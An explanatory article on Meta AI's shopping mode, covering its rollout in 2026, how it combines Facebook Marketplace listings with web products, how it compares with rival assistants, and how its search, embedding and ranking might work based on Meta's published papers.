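# Meta AI's shopping mode: Facebook Marketplace listings and web results in one conversation

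## What is Meta AI's shopping mode, and where did it come from?

On 12 May 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, extended its AI assistant's shopping mode to search both nearby Facebook Marketplace listings and products from across the internet in a single request. Used and new goods now appear together, with a map of where each item is. Meta announced the change, along with live camera assistance in the assistant's app, in an update to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), a post from five weeks earlier.

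Shopping mode is a setting in the Meta AI assistant. A person asks in ordinary words for something such as a winter coat, a present for a sister, or ideas for a bare living room, and the assistant suggests products and buying ideas. When the mode launched in April 2026, it was more like a style adviser than a search engine for second-hand goods. Facebook Marketplace listings were added later.

### The assistant, the model and the agent

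Meta AI is an assistant that answers questions in conversation, like OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. It is available in its own app, on meta.ai, on Meta's AI glasses, and inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads. The standalone app launched in April 2025, almost two and a half years after ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *Meta's Consumer AI App Has Persistent Flaws Months After Debut* (2025) found the app inconsistent and not personal enough. The lack of personalization matters for shopping because Meta has since presented its knowledge of its users as the assistant's main advantage over rivals.

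Since 8 April 2026, Meta AI has run on Muse Spark, a large language model that interprets requests and writes the replies. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research unit that Meta set up in 2025 under Alexandr Wang. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) compares it with its predecessor, Llama 4, which was poorly received. Muse Spark can work through a problem in steps and try another approach when the first one fails, while Meta's earlier models answered at once. It handles images as well as text. It can also operate other software and direct several "subagents", helper processes that each take one part of a task. Shopping probably depends most on the ability to operate other software, because the assistant has to look up items listed after the model was trained, such as a desk posted this morning.

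Muse Spark is also closed. Anyone could download, run and modify Meta's earlier models, but Meta keeps this one for its own products and for selected partners in a private preview, so most outsiders can study shopping mode only by using it. In the test scores that Meta published at launch, the model came close to its main competitors but did not beat them on every test. The scores that Kahn reported cover science, health and safety, so they are little evidence of how well the model chooses products.

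Meta uses the name Muse for both a series of models, of which Muse Spark was the first, and a separate product, a personal AI agent. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) covered the agent's announcement on 8 September 2026. An AI agent takes actions for a user as well as answering questions. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), this one works on its own computer in Meta's cloud, where it can fill in forms, negotiate and, once the user approves, pay. Both the agent and Meta AI run on Muse Spark, but a person using shopping mode is not using the agent. Some articles from the spring of 2026, before Meta released the agent, shorten the model's name to "Muse".

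The model has also changed. On 2 September, Meta released version 1.3, which it says performs better in coding and agentic tasks, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Observations of the assistant from May may therefore no longer hold.

### Marketplace listings and product catalogues

Facebook Marketplace is a service for buying and selling goods, many of them used and best suited to local sale. It opened in October 2016 to adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. *Introducing Marketplace* (Ku, 2016) explains that Facebook launched it because people already traded with one another in Facebook Groups, with more than 450 million visiting buy-and-sell groups each month.

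A seller can easily create a listing by adding a photo, entering a name, description and price, confirming a location and picking a category. Originally, Facebook handled neither payment nor delivery, so buyers messaged sellers to arrange both. Sellers can now offer shipping and generate prepaid labels, and Meta AI can draft the listing from the photos. But the information available to a search is still mostly photos, a short description, a price and a rough location.

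There are a great many of these listings. In March 2026 Meta put the number at more than 3.5 million new ones every day in the United States and Canada. In July the company gave a worldwide figure of 430 million items a month, in Meta's *Introducing Seller, an App for Facebook Marketplace Sellers* (2026). At 30 days to the month, the North American rate comes to roughly 105 million, or about a quarter of the world total, if Meta counted both in the same way. Retail TouchPoints' *Facebook Launches Standalone App for Marketplace Sellers* (2026) has a breakdown by category:

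| Category | Items listed each month, worldwide |
|---|---|
| Home decor | more than 75 million |
| Fashion | 60 million |
| Electronics | 45 million |
| Vehicles | 44 million |

These four categories make up a little over half of the 430 million. According to the same article, one in three young adults on Facebook in the United States uses Marketplace daily. All these numbers come from Meta, and the listing totals are not sales figures. Meta also did not explain whether its totals count an unsold item twice if the seller relists it. Even if many listings are duplicates, the May update gave the assistant access to a very large stock of goods, much of which no shop sells.

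Meta's plans for AI shopping began with product catalogues, the files of products, prices and images that businesses upload to Meta, often to advertise on Facebook and Instagram. A catalogue entry is typically for a product the company has in quantity and can reorder. A Marketplace listing is more often for a single item from someone's home, so it is of no use to other buyers once that item is sold.

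### A promise in January and a test in March

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the plan to investors on 28 January 2026 in the company's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026). After talking about merging language models with the recommendation systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, he explained what this would mean for commerce. He said Meta's advertising helps businesses find the people interested in their products, and new "agentic shopping tools" would let people find a very specific set of products "from the businesses in our catalogue". He wanted the tools to work both in the feeds and in messaging between customers and businesses.

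Zuckerberg's promise covered businesses and their catalogues, but not private sellers. When Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked about the long-term revenue that might justify Meta's spending on AI, Zuckerberg apologised in advance for a lack of detail and mentioned "a number of things on shopping and commerce" that excited him. On the same call, the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that in early tests people engaged more with Meta AI when its responses were personalised, and that Meta expected to personalise them much further during the year.

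Within five weeks, Meta had given a shopping tool to some people in the United States, but only those who used Meta AI in a web browser. The main account is Bloomberg's *Meta Tests AI Shopping Research Tool to Rival ChatGPT, Gemini* (2026), which includes a screenshot from 2 March. Notebookcheck's *Meta reportedly tests an AI shopping tool in the US* reports that the tool appeared on desktop computers as a "Shopping research" option in the box where the user types.

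A request for product suggestions brought up a scrollable row of product images, each captioned with the brand, website and price. Below the images, the assistant gave its reasons in a few bullet points. Users could click through to the retailer but could not pay inside the chat, so this was a modest start if "agentic" means that the software acts for the user. Ticong points out in *Meta Tests AI Shopping Feature in Chatbot for US Users* that OpenAI and Google had already brought shopping features to ChatGPT and Gemini the previous November.

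The test showed what Meta might mean by "personal." When Bloomberg's reporter, who was in New York, asked for puffer jackets, Meta AI mentioned the city and offered women's jackets. Bloomberg concluded that the assistant was using location information Meta already had and inferring gender from the user's name. This single trial of an unfinished feature is good evidence that Meta AI tailored its answers, but it doesn't show how often the assistant did so or how often it guessed wrong.

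A Meta spokesperson confirmed the test to Bloomberg but did not respond when asked whether Meta earns a commission on the products its chatbot recommends, and declined to comment on whether the assistant favours brands that already advertise on Facebook or Instagram. Bloomberg took Zuckerberg's January remark about "our catalogue" as a possible clue. The remark suggests that the tool starts with products from businesses already dealing with Meta, but it doesn't show how the tool ranks those products against one another or against those of a shop that has never bought an advertisement.

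### What the April version did, and what May added

Meta launched shopping mode on 8 April 2026, the same day as Muse Spark. The rollout began in the United States, in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, and Meta promised to expand it to more countries and its other apps in the following weeks. Meta did not mention the March test in its announcement, so it is only a guess, based on timing and purpose, that shopping mode probably grew out of that test.

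If so, the emphasis had moved from comparing products, which Bloomberg had seen the tool do, to inspiration. In April Meta talked about what to wear, how to style a room, and what to buy for someone you know. The mode drew on styling ideas and "brand storytelling" already in Meta's apps, and it showed ideas from the communities and creators (people who build an audience by posting photos and videos) that a person follows. Retail Brew's *Meta introduces new shopping upgrades under AI model Muse Spark* (2026) gave much the same description a week later.

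Meta's own statements are less clear about how a creator's post leads to something a person can buy. Retail TouchPoints' *Meta Debuts Revamped AI Model that Draws on its Social Media Prowess* (2026) partly explained this, reporting that results would include products shared or discussed by the people and companies a user follows. If one of those businesses had uploaded its catalogue to Meta for advertising, the mode could also show product details and listings from it. Meta's April announcement didn't mention catalogues, so this detail comes from the trade press, though it fits what Zuckerberg had told investors in January.

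If someone who followed a few interior designers on Instagram asked how to furnish a small living room, the April version could draw on those designers' posts. If they also followed a lamp maker that had uploaded its catalogue, it could show a lamp with its details. Nothing in Meta's description of the April mode suggests that it would also have shown a better lamp listed on Marketplace three streets away for a fifth of the price.

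Three weeks after the launch, in Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said Meta AI now led in several areas, including shopping, but gave no measurement to support this. Li reported that sessions per user had risen by a double-digit percentage since the assistant switched to Muse Spark. That figure covers all uses of the assistant, so it doesn't show how many people shopped. By then the model was also answering in direct chats across Meta's apps, so the assistant could reach far more people than the small group in the March test.

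The 12 May update added Marketplace as a source. Meta also announced options "from across the internet", but these may not have been new, because the March test had already linked to retailers' websites and Meta had not specified in April whether the launch version searched the wider web. Smaller additions included filters for price, style and distance, and a way to browse the public posts of a chosen brand or creator.

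Marketplace also added another reason to show a product. In April, Meta described products as connected to shoppers through the accounts they follow. Someone selling a second-hand lamp on Marketplace is usually a stranger with no audience or catalogue, so the lamp is shown because it suits the request and is close enough to collect. Meta described ways to search, narrow and browse listings in the update, but did not announce any way to pay for them in shopping mode.

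## What can a shopper do with it, and is the camera part of it?

Someone who needs a desk for a small flat can ask Meta AI once and see used desks from people nearby alongside new ones from shops. They can also start from a photo of a desk they like. Meta announced the live camera and the Marketplace search on the same day, but it has not shown that pointing the camera at a desk brings up listings.

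### Looking for a desk

A shopper opens the Meta AI app, types a request and picks a mode from a menu at the bottom right. The website meta.ai has the same menu. According to Meta's help page *Start a chat with Meta AI*, "Instant" gives quick answers to everyday questions, "Thinking" goes into more depth, and "Shopping" is "a dedicated shopping concierge for you based on your interests and prompt". Meta doesn't promise that the assistant will switch to Shopping when someone asks about desks, so a shopper who leaves it on Instant may get general advice and no listings.

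A sensible request would include a budget and a measurement, such as a desk under $150 and no more than 40 inches wide. According to the help page, Meta AI also uses information the person didn't type: a location that Meta bases on device settings or on activity across its products, the age and gender on their profile, and interests that Meta infers from the posts and advertisements they view. Two people who type the same request may therefore see different desks. Location probably matters most, because it determines which sellers count as nearby. Someone who has just moved could get listings from their old neighbourhood if Meta hasn't updated their location.

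The map that Meta added in May suits a used desk in someone's spare room better than a new desk that ships from a warehouse. Meta didn't explain whether the map leaves out the new desk or shows the shop's nearest branch. The prices may also not be comparable, because a Marketplace seller lists an asking price and often expects the buyer to collect, while an online shop may add a delivery charge. Meta gave no sign that the assistant adjusts for this, so a shopper would need to check before deciding that the used desk is cheaper.

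From there the person can refine the results by price, style or distance. Distance is useful for furniture because a student without a car could look only at desks close enough to carry home. Meta doesn't mention size among the ways to refine a search, though in a small flat the width of a desk probably matters more than its style. The person could include the measurement in the request, but that helps only if the seller has written it down. Marketplace sellers often write very little, and an assistant would struggle to work out a desk's width from one photo with nothing beside it for scale, so the buyer may still have to message several sellers to ask.

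Someone who doesn't know what kind of desk they want can type @ and the name of a brand or creator, such as a furniture maker or a designer who posts about tiny flats, to browse that account's public content. In April the mode drew its ideas from accounts the person already followed, so tagging gives the shopper more control over the source. However, a designer's photo may show a desk that is no longer sold.

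The assistant may also be limited in how far back it can search. On the day Muse Spark launched, the software developer Simon Willison asked Meta AI to list its tools, the functions the model can call while it answers. He reported in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (2026) that the tool for searching Instagram, Threads and Facebook posts covered only those created since 1 January 2025. If tagging relies on the same tool and Meta has kept the limit, a designer's posts from before 2025 won't appear.

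Meta also introduced a grid for scrolling through products. Meta mentioned the grid in the same sentence as tagging, so it isn't clear whether the grid appears in every shopping search or only when the shopper has tagged an account.

### Paying for the desk

Meta's description of the May features covers browsing but not what happens after a shopper finds, say, a good desk. If the desk is used, the next step is likely to open the Marketplace listing and message the seller. If it is new, the shopper probably goes to the retailer's website, as in the March test.

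Meta's App Store description from late May 2026 includes the phrase "Find, compare, and shop products", but "shop" can mean browsing or buying. It is therefore unconfirmed whether shoppers can complete a purchase inside shopping mode.

Shopping mode is easy to confuse with two other ways to buy that Meta has released. One is a one-tap checkout that lets people buy directly from advertisements on Meta's platforms, as Retail TouchPoints reported in April. Shopping mode starts from a person's request instead.

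The other is the separate Muse agent, which people talk to in a dedicated app or in WhatsApp. PPC Land reports that the agent has its own payment card. Many shoppers may prefer to make payments themselves. Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

### Who can use it

The United States is the only country where Meta clearly said it was launching shopping mode. In its May update, Meta wrote that "you" could now search Marketplace, but it named no countries. The countries named for other parts of the rollout don't show where shopping mode works. Social Media Today listed Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore as the first places to get Meta AI on Threads, and Meta said Muse Spark would come to its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses first in the United States and Canada.

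Six days after Meta's announcement, Issa (2026) reported in *It's Gonna Be May… All The Meta News That Dropped This Month* that the new voice conversations were already rolling out in Australia and New Zealand. The shopping features with Marketplace and web products were still "on the way" there. Issa is less clear about the camera, writing that users could already point it at objects but also listing live AI among the features to come.

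Meta warns on its help page and in its App Store description that some features are available only in certain places, but neither lists the countries with shopping mode. A person outside the United States can check by looking for "Shopping" in the menu, although its presence wouldn't prove that the Marketplace search works in that country too.

In April, Retail Brew reported that shopping mode would expand from the Meta AI app to Instagram, where users would find it on the explore page, in the search circle beside "Search with Meta AI". Meta's May announcement confirmed only that Muse Spark was arriving in Instagram and the company's other apps.

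Some people may need an account to use Shopping on the web. Willison had to log in with Facebook or Instagram to use meta.ai in April. Meta's help page now describes logging in as optional, but doesn't make clear whether Shopping works without it.

### Does the camera find products?

Meta has linked still photos to shopping. In April it suggested that people "scan a product and ask how it compares to alternatives", just after an example in which someone photographs an airport snack shelf and Meta AI ranks the snacks by protein. The assistant could rank the snacks from their labels and general knowledge, without looking for anything on sale elsewhere. Comparing a product such as a desk with its alternatives may or may not need a search, so the April suggestion is weak evidence that a photo leads to listings.

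Meta's App Store description is better evidence. Under the heading "Shop smarter", Meta invites people to describe what they want "or snap a photo to find inspiration", and says the assistant will recommend things based on the creators they follow and the brands they love. On its help page, Meta gives a shopping question, "Where can I find this hat?", as an example of what to ask about a photo, but it doesn't show the answer. Meta AI might respond with a link to the exact hat, similar hats or the name of a likely shop. Meta doesn't mention Marketplace in either place.

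The live camera is a separate feature that Meta calls live AI. In the May update, Meta described it under "Voice Conversations" and gave two examples, a landmark someone is passing and something they need help with around the house. Meta described the Marketplace search under another heading, "New Shopping Features", and did not mention a camera there.

The app's instructions are divided the same way. To use the live camera, a person starts a voice chat and taps a button to share what the camera sees. To use Shopping, they choose it from the menu for a typed request. Meta doesn't explain how to do both at once. It says Meta AI can bring up recommendations "from Reels, maps, and more" while someone is talking, and "more" could include desks, but the phrase is too vague to be sure.

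Live AI was available on Meta's glasses before it came to the phone app, so the instructions for the glasses offer some further evidence. According to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, the wearer says "Hey Meta, start live AI" and can then ask several questions without repeating "Hey Meta". The examples include help with preparing a meal. On another help page, Meta suggests asking for a translation of an Italian sign or the name of a houseplant. In none of these examples is the wearer trying to buy anything, though recognising a houseplant is similar to recognising a style of desk, and knowing the name of an item helps in searching for it.

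In April, Meta AI had 16 tools, according to a list Willison obtained. They included a web search, a search of Meta's product catalogue and a tool that finds and labels objects in a picture. When Willison tried the object-labelling tool on a generated image of a raccoon wearing rubbish as a hat, it identified the coffee cup, the banana peel and the newspaper.

None of the 16 tool descriptions mentions finding products that look like a photo. None mentions Marketplace search either, but Meta didn't announce that until a month later. The list came from the assistant, and chatbots can be wrong about their own abilities, but several of the tools worked when Willison used them. The list doesn't rule out camera shopping, because Meta may have added tools since, and a model can also describe a picture in words and search for those words.

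The trade publication The Keyword suggested that people could start from a picture of clothing or furniture and ask Meta AI for similar items or for shops that stock them, but the article doesn't report trying this.

A tester with access to the app could settle much of this in a few minutes by choosing Shopping, uploading a photo of a desk to see whether Marketplace listings come back, then starting a voice chat and pointing the camera at the same desk. No one seems to have published such a test. For now, a shopper can expect a photo to produce ideas and perhaps places to buy, but has no good reason to expect listings from the live camera.

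### How rival assistants compare

Amazon describes a camera feature that Meta's descriptions don't include. When a customer opens Lens Live in the Amazon Shopping app, Amazon says, the camera immediately starts scanning products and the app shows matching items in a swipeable row. Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, can answer questions about them. The matches are goods for sale on Amazon, so a customer who points the phone at a friend's desk will see similar desks to order, but not a neighbour's desk listed on Facebook.

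ChatGPT relies more on the web. Its Shopping Research feature, which OpenAI introduced in November 2025, asks what the person needs and produces a buyer's guide from current information online, according to The Keyword. OpenAI also launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 so that people could buy without leaving ChatGPT, but later dropped it. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* explains that payment was moving to merchants' own apps inside ChatGPT or back to their websites. Meta has not announced a checkout for its shopping mode, which seems less unusual after OpenAI's retreat than it would have in 2025.

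Google has gone further with checkout. Its shopping tools draw on the Shopping Graph, a database that held more than 50 billion product listings when Google published *Shopping made easier with the Gemini app*. Google updates two billion of them every hour. Someone choosing between several desks in Gemini can get a comparison table of their sizes and other features, which would help a person furnishing a small flat more than a style filter would. Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* also describes direct product links and personalised recommendations.

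Google's *Shop with AI Mode* announced a feature in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, that checks out for the shopper when the price is right. In March 2026, Google said shopping in Gemini worked only with eligible merchants and excluded some products, such as alcohol and tobacco.

| | Meta AI shopping mode | ChatGPT | Gemini and AI Mode | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of goods | Marketplace and the web | The web | Google's Shopping Graph | Items on Amazon |
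| Used items from local people | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Search with a picture | Photo for ideas; live camera unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, with a live camera |
| Checkout | None announced | Merchants' apps or websites | Yes, with some merchants | In Amazon's shopping app |
| Whether advertisers get preference | Meta declined to say | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

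A feature marked "unconfirmed" may still be present. These companies change their products often, and the Meta and Google entries are based mainly on descriptions from January to July 2026.

Meta's clearest advantage is in used goods nearby. None of the other three companies owns a local second-hand market on the scale of Facebook Marketplace, so their assistants would have to find a neighbour's desk through another company's website. EMARKETER's *Meta tests AI shopping tool* describes a Google agent that phones nearby stores to check whether they have a product. That could save someone a wasted trip, but it wouldn't find a desk for sale in a private home.

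Advertising is harder to compare, because a company could sell advertisements beside an answer without accepting payment to move a product up the list. Meta declined in March to say whether its assistant favours brands that advertise with it. The same question applies to Google and Amazon, since both sell advertising to merchants whose products their assistants can recommend.

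## How can one answer combine local listings, web products and a photo?

Meta has not published the design of shopping mode. In May it described what people could do with the new features, and *Life After Llama*, an article about Muse Spark's launch, lists the model's architecture and training data as undisclosed. But Meta's engineers have written about Marketplace search since 2018, and their papers show how a search across listings, web products and photos can work. This section infers how shopping mode works from those systems, though Meta may have built it differently.

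In outline, such a system turns the request into a query, searches at least two indexes, removes duplicates and sold items, ranks the rest and writes an answer. TestingCatalog's early report, *Meta starts testing AI Shopping features in Meta AI assistant*, describes a test build of the website in which a prompt with a shopping intent set off a product search, with progress shown while the assistant was "thinking". TestingCatalog also found that Meta was sending some of the assistant's search queries through Google's Gemini 3 models. Meta hasn't said whether it still sends any queries through Gemini now that the assistant runs on Muse Spark.

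### Turning a request into a search

Suppose a shopper asks for a desk under $150, no more than 40 inches wide and close enough to collect. A language model can split the request into an item, a maximum price, a maximum width and a distance, which need different handling. Every listing has a price, so the price limit works as a strict filter. Many sellers leave out the width, so a strict filter on width would exclude many desks that fit. The system should keep those desks and tell the shopper that the width is unknown. "Close enough to collect" contains no number, so the system has to choose a radius or ask.

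Shopping mode probably works like the Marketplace assistant that Yan, Hu and colleagues described in *FaMA* (2025), the closest published design. In that system, Llama 4 extracts the item, price limit and condition from a request such as "show me used iPhone 13 under $200" and passes them to Marketplace's own search engine. It then presents the results, so the model doesn't need built-in information about what is for sale.

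Yan and colleagues reported that the assistant completed 98% of searches in a test that used 100 listings written by a language model, with a second copy of Llama 4 playing the shopper. A search counted as a success if the assistant finished it within five steps, so the figure shows that the model could operate the search tool but is little evidence of whether a person would have liked the results. The researchers also timed themselves on a search with three filters, which took 15 seconds with the assistant and 25 seconds by hand.

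Some requests, such as "something for the corner of my bedroom", don't name a product. Meta already had a system, *HierCat* (2023), that sorted Marketplace searches into product categories. It learned from the listings people engaged with after a search and handled hundreds of millions of searches a day. Muse Spark could probably sort requests itself, with the advantage of also reading the earlier conversation.

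### Embeddings and similarity search

Keyword search fails when the buyer and the seller use different words, for example when the buyer types "small desk" and the seller has written "writing table". Search engines get around this by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that similar things get similar lists.

In a made-up example with only two numbers in each list, the network gives the search "small desk" the numbers (0.8, 0.6), "writing table" (0.6, 0.8) and "desk lamp" (0.8, −0.6). The score for two lists is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. "Small desk" scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with "writing table" and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 with "desk lamp", so the writing table is the closer match even though it shares no word with the search. Because each list, treated as a vector, has length 1, this score is the cosine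 similarity, which can be at most 1. Real embeddings have many more numbers, which the network learns from examples.

Comparing a search with hundreds of millions of listings one at a time would be slow, so search engines group the listings' embeddings into clusters beforehand and look only in the clusters nearest to the search. This is called approximate nearest-neighbour search because it can miss a good match in a cluster it didn't search.

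The same arithmetic works for pictures. A network turns the shopper's photo of a desk into an embedding, and the search engine looks for listing photos with similar embeddings. If engineers train the text and image networks together, the system can also compare a photo with words. Meta's CommerceMM (Yu, 2022) was trained this way on hundreds of millions of examples to place product images and text in the same embedding space. Without such a model, the assistant can describe the photo ("white desk, metal legs, one drawer") and search for that description, but the search can't use details the description leaves out.

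### What Meta built for Marketplace

Marketplace needed image search early because its sellers write so little. In Meta's *Under the hood* (2018), engineers explained that a description could be as brief as "dresser" or "baby stuff", so they indexed each listing by its photos as well as its text. A fast similarity search narrowed down the listings, and a slower, more accurate model ranked those that remained. Meta was also testing a feature that let people photograph something, such as a friend's bag, to find similar items on Marketplace. The company hasn't confirmed that shopping mode can do this.

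The next step was GrokNet, an image recognition system that Bell, Liu and colleagues presented in *GrokNet* (2020). Earlier systems tended to specialise in one kind of product, such as clothes, but Bell and colleagues trained a single model on seven datasets with 83 objectives, 80 for sorting images into categories and three for producing embeddings. The model identified the exact product 2.1 times as accurately as Facebook's previous system.

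Meta's *Powered by AI* (2020) compares GrokNet's embedding to a fingerprint and says it takes up 256 bits per product. At that size, embeddings for the 430 million items people list in a month would need about 14 gigabytes, which fits in one server's memory. Meta also reported that it could recognise 90% of the colours and attributes in home and garden listings, compared with 33% for the text-based system it had used a year earlier. A shopper could therefore find a yellow loveseat even if the seller never mentioned its colour. By 2021, GrokNet was also identifying visually similar products, and Meta planned to let Instagram users search by tapping on an image, according to Meta's *Advancing AI to make shopping easier for everyone* (2021).

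GrokNet could compare pictures, but most people type their searches. Que2Search, which Liu, Rangadurai and colleagues described in *Que2Search* (2021), connected typed searches to listings. One of its two networks, or "towers", produces an embedding of the search, and the other produces an embedding of the listing from its title, description and photos. Because the towers work separately, Meta can process a listing when the seller posts it. Only the search has to be processed when someone searches, and that takes less than 1.5 milliseconds in 99% of cases.

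To train the towers, Liu and colleagues found searches where the person clicked on a listing, messaged the seller and got a reply, all within a short time such as a day. They took this as a sign that the listing suited the search. The model then had to pick the right listing for each search from a batch of 768. When the researchers measured how much each part of a listing mattered, the photos accounted for 55% and the title and description together 25%.

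In one offline test, ROC AUC rose from 0.795 to 0.849. ROC AUC is the chance that a model scores a relevant listing above an irrelevant one, so guessing would score 0.5. In live tests, conversations between buyers and sellers rose 2.8% when Que2Search helped find listings and a further 1.24% when it also helped rank them.

Liu and colleagues also tried using similarity alone for the first stage of ranking. The results became more relevant, but people engaged with them considerably less. A used desk can match the word "desk" perfectly and still interest nobody if it is priced at $900.

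He, Tian and colleagues addressed this problem in *Que2Engage* (2023). They added price, category and time of listing to the listing tower's inputs, but this alone made no difference. On a test of which listings people would engage with, the ROC AUC was 55.85 out of 100, against 55.88 for Que2Search. This was because the wrong answers in each training batch were listings that somebody else had wanted, so the model was rarely trained on relevant listings that people had ignored because of their price.

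He and colleagues therefore added 75 million examples of listings that people had been shown and passed over, and gave the model a separate objective for learning from them. They also hid parts of each listing at random during training so that the model wouldn't rely too heavily on any one part. The engagement score rose to 76.90, while the relevance score barely changed, at 67.21 compared with 67.14. In a two-week live test, engagement rose by 4.5% with no change in the relevance of the ranked results.

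The 2025 successor, *Aug2Search* (Xi, Agrawal and colleagues), addresses poor training data. It used Llama models to clean up listings and generate searches that a buyer might type to find them. With 100 million training examples, a search model trained on this synthetic data reached a ROC AUC of 0.640, compared with 0.600 for one trained on real searches. The test set was 34,000 pairs of searches and listings that people had rated, so the result doesn't show how much live shoppers would notice. The three papers also used different test sets, so the lower scores in 2025 don't mean that Marketplace search had got worse.

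Meta's newest published search design is for posts in Facebook Groups. *Modernizing the Facebook Groups Search to Unlock the Power of Community Knowledge* (Meta, 2026) describes a keyword search and an embedding search that run side by side. A ranking model merges the results, and Llama 3 grades them in testing. The engineers also plan to use large language models in the ranking, and Meta (2025) had already said a search team was exploring this. Meta hasn't said whether Marketplace search now works this way.

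### Searching nearby and across the web

To find local listings, shopping mode probably relies on Marketplace's existing search engine. The 2021 version retrieved listings whose embeddings were similar to the search or whose words matched it, as long as they met limits such as being within 50 miles. Liu and colleagues kept the keyword search because similarity search is poor at enforcing location limits and shoppers' filters, and because checking every listing for similarity takes too much computation.

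The system has to apply the distance limit during the search. If it first found the 100 most similar desks in the country and then dropped the distant ones, a shopper in a small town might be left with none.

It is harder to tell how Meta AI finds products on the web. The tools that Willison listed in April included a web search and a search of Meta's product catalogue. Meta's *Web Crawlers* documentation describes a crawler called Meta-WebIndexer that visits websites to improve Meta AI's search results, so Meta probably has its own web index. A catalogue is easier to search than the web because the business has already put the price and product name in separate fields. On an ordinary web page, software has to work out which number is the price and whether it includes delivery. Brands and retailers send Google their product details directly, according to its *Sources of shopping info*, so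 Google avoids much of this work.

Searching both Marketplace and the web brings in duplicates. Marketplace now shows some items from eBay and Poshmark, according to PhoneArena's *My love-hate relationship with Facebook Marketplace might be over*, so a desk on eBay could appear both as a Marketplace listing and as a web result. The system can compare links, titles and image embeddings to catch this, but it needs different rules for new and used goods. If three shops sell the same new desk, it can show one entry with three prices. If two neighbours are selling used desks of the same model, it should list them separately because their condition may be very different.

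The system should also remove sold items at this point. The safest method is to check each remaining listing against the live Marketplace database just before showing it, because the index may be slightly out of date. For a web product, the nearest equivalent is to reload the shop's page, which is slower.

### Why merging the lists is hard

The system now has two ranked lists, one of nearby used desks and one of desks from the web. Their scores come from different models, so a desk that scores 0.8 in one list may be a poorer match than a desk that scores 0.6 in the other.

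A popular solution is to ignore the scores and use only the positions. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed a very simple formula:

score = 1/(60 + rank in the first list) + 1/(60 + rank in the second list)

First place in one list scores 1/61, or about 0.0164, and second place scores 1/62, or about 0.0161. Because the steps are so small, appearing in both lists can outweigh a high rank in one. An item in 61st place in both lists scores 2/121, about 0.0165, and beats an item that comes first in one list and is missing from the other. In tests on standard document collections, the formula beat the best single system and two older merging methods by 4% to 5% on average. Cormack and colleagues found that 60 worked well but the exact number wasn't critical.

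Their formula assumes that every list ranks the same documents, but engineers also use it when some items are missing from a list. In the version in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), a paper on memory for AI agents, an item gets no points from a list that omits it. That works if the lists overlap. But a neighbour's used desk and a shop's new one will rarely appear in the same list, so almost no item gets points from both. The first desk in each list ties with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. The formula therefore just interleaves the lists, and the best web desk ties for first place even if every web desk is a poor choice.

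So the system needs a common measure of value, which could be money. An example with invented prices shows why it matters what the measure includes. A new desk costs $180 delivered. One used desk costs $70 and is 3 km away, and another costs $45 and is 25 km away. Driving costs $0.40 per km, there and back. The shopper's time is worth $15 an hour, and the trips take 12 minutes and one hour, respectively.

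| Desk | Asking price | With driving | With driving and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, delivered | $180.00 | $180.00 | $180.00 |
| Used, 3 km away | $70.00 | $72.40 | $75.40 |
| Used, 25 km away | $45.00 | $65.00 | $80.00 |

The distant desk is the cheapest if the shopper counts only price and driving. The nearer one becomes cheaper if they value their time at more than $9.25 an hour, so a student with a free afternoon could reasonably prefer the distant desk, and a parent with a full-time job the nearer one. The new desk is the most expensive in every column, but it would be the right choice for someone willing to pay about $105 more for a known width, a right to return it and no lifting.

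Meta's existing systems predict people's behaviour, though Meta could ask people directly instead. According to Meta's *Facebook Marketplace AI system*, the Marketplace feed first narrows the available listings to about 1,000. It then predicts whether the person will click on each one, save it or start a conversation with the seller, using signals such as price and distance. Meta's *Facebook Search AI system* describes a task closer to merging different kinds of results, because search ranks posts, groups, events and Pages in a single list by predicted value.

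Shopping mode may use a predicted value of this sort. If so, Meta would have to decide how much a message to a Marketplace seller counts relative to a click on a shop's website. Clicking takes less effort than sending a message, so counting them equally would probably favour shops. Predicted engagement is also an imperfect measure of what is good for the shopper, since a suspiciously cheap desk may attract many messages.

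*Serving the Long Tail* (2026) describes a holiday rental system that combines two sets of candidates. Those based on travellers' past behaviour keep their order, and properties that match AI-written searches fill the remaining places. A trained model then scores the whole pool again, so the first merge can be crude as long as it gets good candidates into the pool. In a search for desks, the first merge could reserve places for both used and new ones before a later model compares them.

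Another option is to let the language model do the ranking. If a listing says "collection only, third floor, no lift", the model can move it down for someone who lives alone. In an experiment on choosing software tools, GPT-4.1 ranked the candidates better than reciprocal rank fusion did. *ToolDreamer* (2025) still kept the formula as its default, because it gives the same result every time, while the model costs more and sometimes refuses the instruction. A language model can also be biased towards some products, so Meta would need to test the model's choices as well as its speed.

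### Writing the answer and refining it

To write the answer, the language model needs each remaining item's price, distance, condition and link, along with any description from the seller. A careful design would have ordinary software print the price and draw the map directly from the database, so that a mistake by the model couldn't change them. The model would only explain why each desk might suit the buyer, and its mistakes could still affect that explanation.

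When the shopper replies "closer, and less modern", the system has to decide whether to filter the list it already has or search again. Removing the distant desks from the list is quicker, but it can miss good options nearby. If the first search covered 50 miles and kept the 40 best desks, perhaps only two of those are within walking distance, while dozens of others nearby never made the list. A new search with a smaller radius would find them. "Less modern" changes what counts as similar, so it also requires a new embedding and a new search.

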